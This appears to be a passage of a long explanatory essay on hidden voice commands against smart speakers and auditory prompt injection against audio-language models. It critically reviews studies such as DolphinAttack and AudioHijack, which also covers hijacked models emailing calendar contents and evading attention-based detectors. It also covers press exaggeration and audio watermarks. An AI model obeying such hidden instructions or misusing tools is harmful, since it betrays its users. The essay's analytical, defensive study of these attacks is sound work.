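In January 2017 a presenter on San Diego television talked about a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. Viewers complained that his words had set off their Echos, which tried to order dollhouses too. Three months later Burger King broadcast an advertisement in which an actor asked "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and viewers' Google Home speakers started to answer.

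Everyone in the room could hear and understand the words in both broadcasts, so neither contained a hidden command. The assistants responded because they accepted instructions from any voice, including one on television. Hidden commands rely on the same weakness.

### An Echo that obeyed its own speaker

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Echo Dot carried out commands played in ordinary synthetic speech through its own loudspeaker. An attacker first had to get the audio onto the device, either by persuading the owner to open a malicious radio app or by connecting a phone over Bluetooth while visiting the home.

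With help from a second flaw in the Echo, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed phone calls in 11 of 15, changed calendar entries in 8 of 9 and bought something from Amazon in all 5. The paper's headline success rate of 99% applies only to an Echo with several objects close around it. In other positions the average was above 50%. Five purchases out of five is also weak evidence that the method almost always works, since a method that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five attempts about 5% of the time.

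The researchers then put an Echo in three volunteers' homes to find out whether people would notice the commands. Everyone in the same room heard them, and so did everyone in the next room unless the door was closed. With the door closed, one person mistook the sound for somebody talking outside the window. People further away heard nothing, so the commands were covert only when nobody was near.

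The volunteers were much better at noticing something odd than at recognising an attack. In another test, the Echo was already running a malicious app that posed as Alexa and recorded what people said to it. Everyone noticed that the answers came slowly but blamed a bug. One person restarted the device after seeing a blinking light. The others carried on, and the app captured all 41 of the group's requests.

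Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. That November, it was still working on fixes, which it planned to release in December.

### Commands that sound like noise

By then, researchers had spent several years making commands that people could not understand. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands until they were hard for people to understand but a phone could still recognise them. They played these through loudspeakers in a conference room, with recorded background noise, to an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4 about three metres away, both using Google's recogniser. Separately, paid online workers wrote down what they heard. The workers could replay each clip and earned a bonus for every correct answer, so they had a better chance of understanding a command than someone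 who overheard it once.

| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, distorted speech | People, normal speech | People, distorted speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Distorting "OK Google" stopped people from understanding it while phones still recognised it, as the researchers intended. The distorted "Call 911" confused the phones instead, and people still understood it, although the researchers had listened to the clip beforehand and judged it unintelligible. They suggest that Americans know the phrase so well that they can recognise it from very little, much as a suggested phrase helps people to hear words in reversed speech. An attacker's own opinion that a command is hidden is therefore poor evidence that other people won't understand it.

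The commands were also loud. They reached the phones at about 88 decibels, far above the level of ordinary conversation, against background noise of 73. Engineers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of a sound with the power of a disturbance:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of signal ÷ power of noise)

A ratio of 15 decibels means the command had about 32 times the power of the noise. The phones stopped detecting speech when the ratio fell below 5 decibels, or when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

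Carlini and colleagues produced much less intelligible commands when they had white-box access, meaning they knew the model's internal parameters. Their target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no other noise, Sphinx recognised one command 82 times out of 100. The online workers tried 377 times to write down commands of this kind and captured the meaning only once.

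In a further test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two phrases of normal speech. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently did not think it was speech. They did hear it, though. The commands resembled white noise, and someone in a quiet room could easily notice a sudden hiss from a loudspeaker.

### Commands above the range of hearing

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), a different team from the one that tested the Mandarin voices, removed the audible noise by sending commands as ultrasound. Microphone hardware slightly distorts what it receives, which can turn an ultrasonic signal into ordinary speech inside the device while people nearby hear nothing.

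They tried this on 16 types of device and 7 recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa, Google Now and the navigation system of an Audi. Nearly all of them responded. The researchers got phones to start video calls and switch to airplane mode, for example. In most tests they used a laboratory signal generator and a specialised ultrasonic loudspeaker, which faced the device's microphone across a table. The greatest distance at which a command worked varied widely:

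| Device | Greatest distance for a command |
|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm |
| iPhone 5s | 7.5 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | No command worked |

All the iPhones in the table ran Siri, so the differences between them come largely from their microphones and circuits. The iPhone 6 Plus woke up when the loudspeaker was 2 centimetres away but did not carry out any command. A result for one phone is therefore a poor guide to the next model, even when both run the same assistant.

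Background noise also reduced the success rate. An Apple Watch carried out an ultrasonic command to turn on airplane mode every time with recorded office noise, 80% of the time with café noise, and 30% of the time with street noise.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people cannot hear the commands because the frequencies are above 20 kHz, and do not rely on a listening test. The argument is sound for a perfect loudspeaker, but real equipment can add lower frequencies that people do hear. The researchers' own portable version, built around a phone, made a noise like crickets at some settings. It also had a shorter reach, at most 27 centimetres. The researchers acknowledge that even a silent command could expose an attack, since the phone may light up or reply aloud.

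An ultrasonic attack needs unusual equipment close to the victim. Xia, Chen and Xu's *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (2023) demonstrated an attack that avoids this by playing the command through the victim's own speaker. The sound is just below 20 kHz, where ordinary loudspeakers still work. *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), a statement from Chen's university, UTSA, lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana among the vulnerable assistants.

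"Inaudible" describes these commands less accurately than it describes ultrasonic ones. The DolphinAttack researchers avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. Office workers might not notice a command in this range, but a teenager at home might find it annoying. A voice file sampled at 24 kHz could not contain these commands or ultrasonic ones.

### Commands masked by other sound

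A hidden command can also lie within the normal range of hearing, underneath speech or music that people hear plainly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to recordings so that a recogniser would transcribe them as sentences the researchers had chosen. If x is the original recording, δ is the added disturbance and f is the recogniser, they wanted

f(x + δ) = the chosen sentence

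with δ as faint as possible. They had white-box access to DeepSpeech, a recogniser from Mozilla. They took 100 recordings and chose 10 wrong sentences for each, and DeepSpeech produced the wrong sentence every time.

The disturbance was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They describe the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original and the disturbance as nearly inaudible, but they based these descriptions on measurements of the sound and did not run a listening test. The effect disappeared when they played the audio through a loudspeaker to a microphone, and even a little random noise in the file could remove it.

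Two groups then tried to hide the disturbance better by placing it where louder parts of the recording would mask it. Schönherr and colleagues attacked the recogniser Kaldi and found that it got more words of the hidden sentence wrong when they kept the changes more strictly below the threshold of hearing. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser, with white-box access.

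Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered audiobook clips as the planted sentence, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. It did better on the altered clips because the researchers had adjusted each one until Lingvo produced the planted sentence.

Qin and colleagues also ran the listening tests that the earlier work lacked. They recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones, and gave each person one of three tests.

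| Test | Unaltered clips | Clips by Qin and colleagues | Clips by Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original out of a pair | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners reported noise in two-thirds of the 2018 clips, so those clips were not nearly inaudible. The alterations in the newer clips were much harder to notice when people heard the clips on their own, as a victim would. The small difference between these clips and unaltered ones could be due to chance.

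In a forced-choice listening test like this one, people must pick the original out of each pair even if they hear no difference, so guessing alone would score about 50%. By the same calculation as for Claude's coin-flip advice, a score of 66% implies that listeners heard the difference in about 32% of the pairs and guessed in the rest. The paper's title calls the examples imperceptible, which is too strong, though "hard to notice without the original" would be fair.

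The masked clips, like the earlier ones, worked only when fed to the recogniser as files. When Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of a room, none succeeded. They then made sturdier clips, which succeeded about half the time in simulated rooms. However, 83% of listeners heard noise in these clips, compared with 6% for unaltered ones. The researchers acknowledge that even the sturdier clips "do not play fully over-the-air" and that solving this would be necessary to demonstrate a practical security concern.

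Other researchers have made disguised commands that work through the air, but the changes are easier to hear. Esposito and colleagues hid some of these in songs and tested them in their self-command attack, in which an Echo acts on commands from its own speaker. At best, only 2 of 100 samples got the Echo to complete a command, and samples that had worked once worked again only 15% of the time on average. Some samples woke the device far more often when a separate loudspeaker played them nearby. The researchers concluded that hidden commands were too unreliable for the self-command attack and used plain speech, which anyone at home could hear.

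### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is for a device to beep, vibrate or light up when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues consider such alerts worthwhile because they cost little, but expect people to get used to them. People may also not know what an alert means. In a survey of 18 Echo owners by Esposito and colleagues, only 27% knew that a green light means the device is making a call.

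Asking the user to confirm a command adds protection only if an attacker cannot supply the answer. A fixed "yes" helps little because the attacker can play that too, as the Echo experiments confirmed. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the audio puzzles that websites used to tell people from software, in which a distorted voice reads digits or letters. Google's recogniser solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles from one supplier and more than half of those from another. Recognisers have improved much since 2016, so a puzzle that stopped one today would probably also stop many people.

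Speaker verification, which checks whether a command comes from the owner's voice, would have prevented both of the 2017 broadcasts from setting off speakers. But DolphinAttack found that Siri checked the voice only for the words "Hey Siri" and then accepted commands from anyone. Carlini and colleagues also warned that attackers might imitate the owner, and voice cloning has since become much easier. A smart speaker shared by a family would also have to recognise several voices and still respond to guests.

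Esposito and colleagues propose two checks that do not depend on who is speaking. A device could ignore wake words in audio it is playing, which would stop an Echo from commanding itself without inconveniencing anyone. It could also test whether a sound comes from a living person or a loudspeaker, which would cover more attacks but would also shut out people who speak through a communication device.

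Hidden commands tend to be fragile, so slightly degrading all incoming audio can disable them. Carlini and colleagues tested this by discarding a random part of each recording. Without this defence, Google's recogniser correctly transcribed 41.7% of the distorted commands. When the researchers kept 80% of the audio, this fell to 7.5%, but accuracy on normal speech also dropped by about 14%. Keeping 92% barely affected accuracy on normal speech, but the recogniser still transcribed 26.6% of the distorted commands correctly.

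They also trained software to recognise distorted commands. It caught 99.8% of the kind it had learnt from, but only 69% of the white-box commands, which it had not seen before. A defence that works on known attacks may do much worse against new ones.

The software also wrongly rejected about 2 in 1,000 normal commands, and attacks are presumably far rarer than that. If 10 commands in a million were attacks and the software caught them all, it would also reject about 2,000 genuine ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. This would be tolerable if the user only had to repeat a request, but an alarm would be almost useless as evidence that somebody had attacked the device.

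A more direct remedy for ultrasonic commands is to build microphones that do not respond to ultrasound. The DolphinAttack researchers cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. For devices already in use, they trained software to recognise the traces the attack leaves in a recording. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but with so few recordings, the true error rate could be almost 20%. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a later system, EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and usually identified the direction they came from.

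Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2016 that attackers would keep an advantage as long as people and machines processed speech differently. *Dompteur* (2021) tries to reduce that difference by filtering out sounds that people cannot hear, including those masked by other sounds, before the audio reaches the speech recogniser Kaldi. Kaldi remained accurate on normal speech. Attackers with full knowledge of the filter could still make Kaldi transcribe sentences they chose, but less effectively, and a listening test confirmed that their altered audio sounded poor.

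Dompteur therefore tries to make successful attacks audible rather than prevent them all. This is a realistic aim, because someone who hears a strange noise before their phone acts has a chance to intervene. The filter would probably not stop an ultrasonic command, though, because the microphone turns the ultrasound into speech at ordinary frequencies before the recording reaches the software. A device would therefore need a better microphone as well as a filter.

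### What carries over to current assistants

Much of the equipment in these experiments is now obsolete. Microsoft has retired Cortana, Google has replaced Google Now, and few people still use an iPhone 4s. The results depended heavily on individual microphones and recognisers, so they do not show whether a phone or speaker sold in 2026 would respond to the same sounds.

The need for white-box access is less reassuring than it was in 2019. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists later attacks that do not require it, including some on commercial speech services. It also describes a shift in research towards models that process sound or video together with language.

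A successful command could also do more now than in 2017, when an assistant could open a website or place a call. GPT-Live users can operate connected apps by voice.

The hidden and inaudible commands described here all came from researchers, who tested them on their own equipment or with volunteers. The 2017 broadcasts reached people who had not agreed to an experiment, but with words that anyone could hear. Esposito and colleagues cite one study that looked for real misuse of a related technique, in which an Alexa app takes a name that sounds like another app's so that people open it by mistake. That study examined more than 90,000 apps and found no systematic use of the technique, but it did not look for inaudible commands.

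A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, so it is better to check the device's history. A recogniser has to turn a hidden command into text before the assistant can act on it, and Amazon stores recordings of Echo commands by default. The history of a hijacked speaker should therefore contain a command that nobody remembers giving.

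## Hidden instructions to audio-language models

An audio-language model processes sound directly, so it can act on a recording without first transcribing it. If a smart speaker is hijacked, its history should show the hidden command as text, but the only evidence that an audio-language model was hijacked may be an odd reply or an email the user didn't ask it to send.

The line between a command and other sound is also less clear. People ask audio-language models to summarise meetings, identify music or answer questions about a podcast. The user's request is then an instruction, and the recording is data for the model to work on. But the model takes in both together and generates its reply according to

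p(reply | request, recording)

which is the probability of each possible reply given the request and the recording. Nothing in this expression restricts the recording to the role of data. Developers train models to follow the user's request, but this is a learnt tendency and not a fixed rule, so a sound in the recording can sometimes have the effect of an instruction. When a third party puts it there, security researchers call the attack auditory prompt injection.

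An attacker could speak the instruction, but anyone who played the recording would hear it. A covert attack needs a recording that sounds ordinary to people but still changes what the model does. This need for concealment distinguishes injection from a jailbreak, in which a user tries to make a model break its safety rules and has nobody to hide the audio from.

### What AudioHijack achieved

In May 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues presented *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The paper describes the first systematic test of such an attack, which they named AudioHijack.

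The researchers assume an attacker who can alter a recording that someone else will later give to an audio-language model, but who cannot see or change what that person asks. The same recording therefore has to work whether the user wants a summary or a translation. The attacker also has white-box access to the model, which is realistic for the 13 models in the main experiments because their developers publish the parameters. These models included Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and three smaller ones designed for mobile devices.

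The researchers tried to make each model give ten particular replies, which fell into five groups:

- saying that it could not hear the audio
- refusing the user's request
- stating something false
- passing on a malicious link
- taking on a different identity

They tested every combination of model and reply with 100 user requests that they had not used in preparing the audio, which makes 13 × 10 × 100 = 13,000 trials. These trials were not all independent, because there were only 130 combinations, and one recording that worked well could add nearly 100 successes to the total.

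Chen and colleagues checked whether the exact words they wanted appeared in the reply, and they had three other AI models judge whether the reply amounted to the intended misbehaviour. The exact words appeared in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the type of misbehaviour, and the judges counted 84% to 94% as successes. For refusals, the exact-word check is more convincing, because a model may refuse a request for ordinary reasons but is unlikely to use the attacker's exact words by chance. The judges could identify cases where the words appeared but the attack still failed. For example, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

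The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 79% to 96% on 13 models. Both ends of that range come from a separate tool-use experiment on only three of the models. Across all 13, the range was 84% to 94%.

SpeechGPT resisted the attacks much better than the other 12 models. It produced the attacker's words in only 23% to 57% of trials, and the judges counted 15% to 42% as successes, while the other models averaged above 90% on both measures. The researchers attribute this to how SpeechGPT represents sound. It has only 1,000 codes for slices of audio, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, so a small change in the sound may not change the code. This is plausible, but SpeechGPT is also older and differs from the other models in other ways. Using such coarse codes for safety would probably also lose some of the detail that makes direct audio input useful.

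### Unauthorised use of tools

For the tool experiment, Chen and colleagues gave three models simulated access to web search, file downloads, a calendar and email. They then tried to make the models use these tools without the user asking.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
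| Read the calendar and email its contents | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges cover two versions of the same attack. To count as a success, the model had to call the tool, write the call correctly, and give it the right details. For Voxtral-Mini's calendar result, the three rates were

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

so nearly all the failures came at the first step. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, which stopped the attack because the attacker could not answer. This is a modest but useful defence, provided that the user hears what they are approving. In the Gemini read-aloud flaw, users said "yes" to one question and authorised something else.

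A hidden signal can have an obvious effect, so whether an attack stays covert depends partly on whether the assistant can use tools. Someone whose assistant refuses to summarise a meeting will notice immediately, though they may blame a bug, as the volunteers with the compromised Echo did. A false statement or a malicious link is also visible to the user, and works only if the user trusts it. An email that the assistant sends in the background could go unnoticed. The experiments involved no users, so they do not show how often people would notice these effects or fall for them.

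### Results on commercial models

The researchers also sent altered audio to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer commercially. They used the companies' official interfaces for developers.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
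| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. For each type of misbehaviour, the researchers picked 50 trials that had already succeeded on a model they ran themselves, and then tried them on the commercial version. The table therefore shows how often a working attack went on working. On the local copy of Voxtral-Mini, the five tool experiments succeeded 86% of the time on average. If 65% of those successes carry over and none of the failures do, the overall rate is

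0.86 × 0.65 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. With only 50 trials behind each figure, a rate near 50% could also be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

The first two commercial models were close counterparts of ones the researchers had on their own computers. Voxtral Small is a better test of attacking a model the attacker does not have, because its language model is different and much larger. The attack succeeded less often than on Voxtral Mini for every type of misbehaviour, and the drop was largest for malicious links, where a single wrong character can ruin the result. Even so, Voxtral Small processes sound with the same component as Voxtral Mini, so the attacker still had access to a related model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not transfer well enough between models, especially those from different families.

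That limit leaves the most widely used assistants largely untested. Chen and colleagues mention ChatGPT and Gemini Live as products that take in outside audio, but did not test them. OpenAI does not publish the parameters of its voice models, so an attacker would need either a similar open model or a method that works without the parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest research on the second possibility, and attacks on speech recognisers have already moved in that direction, so keeping the parameters secret may not protect these products for long.

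### Whether people can hear it

Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible in their paper's title, which is a claim about human perception, but they report that none of their experiments involved human subjects. They relied on software that compares an altered recording with a reference recording. They also put samples online for anyone to hear, but a visitor who already knows that the audio contains an attack doesn't listen to it as a victim would.

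Their main measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which was 29.3 decibels for speech, 28.6 for other sounds and 30.1 for music. At 29 decibels, the ratio of the sound's power to the disturbance's power is

10^(29/10) ≈ 794

so the disturbance had about 1/800 of the power of the sound. This seems tiny, but human hearing covers an enormous range. Ordinary conversation, at about 60 decibels, has a million times the power of the faintest tone that a young person can hear. One eight-hundredth of a million is 1,250, so a disturbance at that level would still have more than a thousand times the power of the faintest audible tone. Someone in a quiet room could easily hear it on its own.

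Whether listeners hear the disturbance beneath speech depends on masking. A single average measures this poorly, because the speech may cover the disturbance while someone is talking but leave it audible in the pauses.

Such a figure can be misleading. The clips from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack had a similar one, about 31 decibels, yet most of Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in them. AudioHijack's figure was calculated differently, so its clips are not necessarily as noticeable. The choice of calculation can make a large difference. In one example from *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, the standard method gives a distortion level of −48 decibels and a stricter one gives −25.

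AudioHijack's figures also depend on an unusual reference. The altered recordings sound more echoing than the originals, and the researchers compared them with a version of the original that had a similar echo. If x is the original, r is the echoing version and a is the altered recording, the whole change is

a − x = (a − r) + (r − x)

The signal-to-noise ratio counts only the first part, a − r, as noise and leaves out the added echo, r − x, however clearly people can hear it. The researchers compared the output of rival methods, which do not add an echo, with the original recordings, so AudioHijack's advantage over them partly reflects the different reference.

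Chen and colleagues call this a fair comparison, and for some purposes it is. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to find an echo suspicious, since many recordings are made in echoing rooms. This supports the claim that the audio sounds natural, but it doesn't show that people cannot perceive the change. Someone who knows the song or attended the meeting might well notice it.

The researchers used a program called PESQ to estimate how people would rate the altered speech. It detected some loss of quality even against the echoing reference, giving an average score of 3.16 on a scale that runs to about 4.5. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a PESQ score of 3.0 as fair to good, and acknowledges that its own disturbances, at 27 decibels, may be faintly audible in pauses.

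Other 2026 studies did test altered audio on human listeners, with mixed results. In *GhostWord* (2026), 20 listeners identified the altered word 42.4% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. In *Hearing Without Noticing*, just over half of the 200 participants mistook altered audio for harmless audio. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports that listeners rated its altered audio as acceptable, but explicitly does not claim "true imperceptibility".

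*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for an inaudible disturbance. Listeners rated the disturbance's audibility at 1.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.17 for clean audio. It made models worse at understanding recordings but did not give them instructions, which is probably harder. Attacks that are harder to hear can also be less effective. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), people usually missed the quietest added speech, but the speech that misled the model most often was loud enough for everyone to notice.

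AudioHijack's recordings could fall anywhere in this range. It is reasonable to guess that the changes are hard to notice for a listener who hears an altered recording once and has no original to compare it with, but showing that they are imperceptible would require a listening test.

### From a file to a real device

The researchers ran the open models on their own machines and accessed the commercial ones over the internet. They state that they did not examine phones, smart speakers or complete products in which a model works alongside other software. A real assistant might limit which tools the model can use or ask for confirmation outside the conversation, so the results could overstate the risk. They could also understate the harm, because a real assistant might give a hijacked model access to more private information than the experiment did.

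Microsoft made a similar point in a response quoted by Christian in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. The company said that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that it gives developers tools to add further protection. Its description of the study is accurate, but its response leaves much of the responsibility with developers, who may not know that an ordinary recording can trigger a tool. Chen and colleagues had told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem and supplied examples. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment.

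Success also depended on the length of the recording. Against the smallest model, Gemma-3n, it fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one, where the altered part made up a smaller share. The researchers could recover most of this loss, and their hardware could not handle longer recordings. The result therefore offers little reassurance about hour-long meetings, which are among the situations that worry them most.

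Ordinary compression is not a dependable safeguard either. Many apps compress audio before a model receives it, which can remove small alterations. But Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) found in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that some altered audio still works after common forms of compression.

### Attempts to detect the attack

Chen and colleagues found no existing defence made for this kind of attack, so they adapted several from text and speech recognition. In one, they warned the model about injections and showed it examples. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most types of misbehaviour.

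They also had the model check whether its own reply matched what the user had asked for. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It caught openly malicious replies more often than refusals and claims not to hear the audio, which it almost never caught. Those replies look like ordinary failures, and a model hijacked into saying it cannot hear a recording has no obvious way to detect that this is false.

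Two further methods checked for tampering by examining how the model responded to the audio. The first hid parts of the recording and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At the setting where false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%. The second slightly distorted the whole recording. This had exposed attacks on speech recognisers, but here it did little better than guessing.

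The most successful detector examined the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the reply. In a hijacked model, the balance of attention between the recording and the user's request shifted in a consistent way. The detector caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (precision).

The researchers then tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it. Recall fell to 69% and precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector therefore missed 31% of attacks, up from 7%. The 31% figure is the better guide to how the detector would perform in practice, because attackers can learn about it from the paper.

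Even the first figures would look worse in everyday use, where attacks would be much rarer than in the test. Suppose that half the test recordings were attacks. The share of harmless recordings that set off a false alarm would then be

0.93 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9%. If only one recording in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise roughly 200 false alarms for each attack it caught.

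Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this detector, which rules out most users. A simpler precaution is to limit what the model can do while it handles outside audio. An assistant summarising a podcast does not need to send email, and if it cannot, a hidden instruction to send one will fail even if nobody detects it. Such limits would not stop a false summary, but they would prevent the most damaging results in the tool experiment.

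### How the press described it

Many news reports presented the experiment as a demonstration on household devices. The Independent's headline, *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026), named smart speakers, although the researchers had not tested any. The article quoted their call for tests on real devices only at the end. It also gave the success rate as 79% to 90% instead of 79% to 96%, and called the method a jailbreak, which hides that the victim is the user.

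Christian, writing for Futurism, asks readers to imagine a background video that hijacks a smart speaker and opens their bank accounts, and says researchers have shown that this is possible. But the experiments fed the audio directly to a model. If a video were playing in a room, the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone would distort the audio, which made many earlier attacks on speech recognisers fail. Christian does explain that the attackers needed the model's parameters, an important condition that the Independent left out.

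"Inaudible" was the most common exaggeration. Christian describes the sounds as "completely undetectable to the human ear", but no listening test supports this. The word is also misleading because AudioHijack changes a recording that people can hear, while "inaudible" suggests a separate sound that nobody can hear, like the ultrasonic commands to phones. CyberInsider uses the word in its headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, but writes "nearly imperceptible" in the text. The researchers are partly responsible, because they claim more in their title than they measured.

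The number of reports adds little to the evidence, because they describe the same experiment. On a web page about the paper, Chen and colleagues list six outlets that followed an original report in IEEE Spectrum, and say that many outlets reprinted it. The story also entered the OECD's public database of AI incidents as *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that repeats the claim that the attack works on smart speakers. Someone who found the claim in a newspaper, a technology site and the OECD database might reasonably think that three groups had confirmed it.

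One account came closer to describing how the recordings probably sound. Feedbagel's *Hidden audio signals can hijack AI voice assistants into performing unauthorized actions* quotes an imagined scenario in which an employee joins a Zoom call with altered music in the background. The people on the call notice nothing wrong except "maybe just a little more of an echo than usual".

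## Watermarks, data sounds and traits passed between models

AI companies add watermarks to generated speech to identify its origin. Unlike AudioHijack's alterations, these watermarks are not designed to change what a listener or a device does, but they show that everyday AI speech can carry information that is not in the words and that most people never notice.

### What a watermark adds to speech

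San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe a system called AudioSeal, which consists of two neural networks that they trained together. The first, the generator, takes finished speech s and produces a faint extra sound δ. The file that people hear is then

marked speech = s + δ

The second network, the detector, estimates whether the mark is present at each of the 16,000 points in a second of audio, so it can pick out one second of AI speech inside a ten-second recording.

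AudioSeal can also store a 16-bit message, which is enough to give each of 65,536 (2¹⁶) versions of a speech model its own number. As ordinary text, 16 bits would hold two letters, and "do it", the phrase in the Judas Priest case, would need 40 bits. Another system, WavMark, fits 32 bits into each second of sound. Editing the audio damages the message, so the usable capacity is smaller than these figures. When San Roman and colleagues simulated 10,000 model versions and edited the clips in various ways, AudioSeal identified the right version for only 56% of the clips.

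The generator learnt to put the extra sound where the speech would mask it. In a listening test, people gave speech marked by AudioSeal an average score of 77 out of 100 and unmarked speech 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Speech marked by WavMark scored 72, although its mark was much fainter (38 decibels below the speech, compared with 26 for AudioSeal). The margins of error overlap, so AudioSeal may not sound better than WavMark, but the fainter mark was clearly not an improvement. As with AudioHijack, the signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to what people hear.

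San Roman and colleagues call the mark imperceptible, which slightly overstates what their test showed. Listeners rated sound quality, and someone can hear a difference without thinking it makes a recording worse. A forced-choice listening test would have tested this more directly. Still, a person who hears a marked clip once, without the original for comparison, would be unlikely to notice anything.

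Google's watermark, SynthID, is much more widely used. According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, the audio version is part of the sound itself, not a label attached to the file, and Google uses it to mark speech from its live translation system. ElevenLabs, a large supplier of synthetic voices, also adds SynthID marks to the audio it generates. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers a public detector that checks images, video and audio from Google and from partners that include OpenAI and NVIDIA.

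An earlier page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, describes the mark as imperceptible to humans. Google's current product page does not state how many bits the audio mark holds or how listeners responded to it, so AudioSeal provides better evidence about what a watermark does to speech. But SynthID is so widely used that a great many people have now heard AI voices containing a signal they did not notice. People who say that AI voices contain hidden signals are right about that, but there is no evidence that the marks influence listeners.

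### How well the marks survive

A watermark is useful only if it survives compression, copying and editing. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and three other systems on 200 five-second clips of speech. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips, then counted how many marked clips it caught.

| Processing | Marked clips that the five detectors caught |
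|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% for four systems, 64% for the fifth |
| Added echo | 83% to 100% |
| AI noise removal | 0% to 4% |

Detection of the watermarks held up well after MP3 compression but very poorly after processing with newer software. Some AI codecs, which compress speech and use a neural network to rebuild it, also brought detection close to zero. O'Reilly and colleagues state that low-bitrate AI codecs defeat all five systems. This slightly overstates the result, because one watermark remained detectable in about 40% of clips after three of the codecs. Several other AI codecs did not affect detection of AudioSeal's watermark.

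The problem remained in late 2026. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, point out that services now routinely use AI codecs and noise removal to store and transmit audio, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. They propose a more robust watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) adds that a system trained to withstand one AI codec may still fail with another, though training on two recent codecs together gave promising results with codecs not used in training.

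A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person was speaking. A positive result is much more informative, although San Roman and colleagues point out that if a detector wrongly flagged one clip in a thousand, a platform handling a billion clips a day would have to check about a million false alarms daily.

### Why a watermark is not a command

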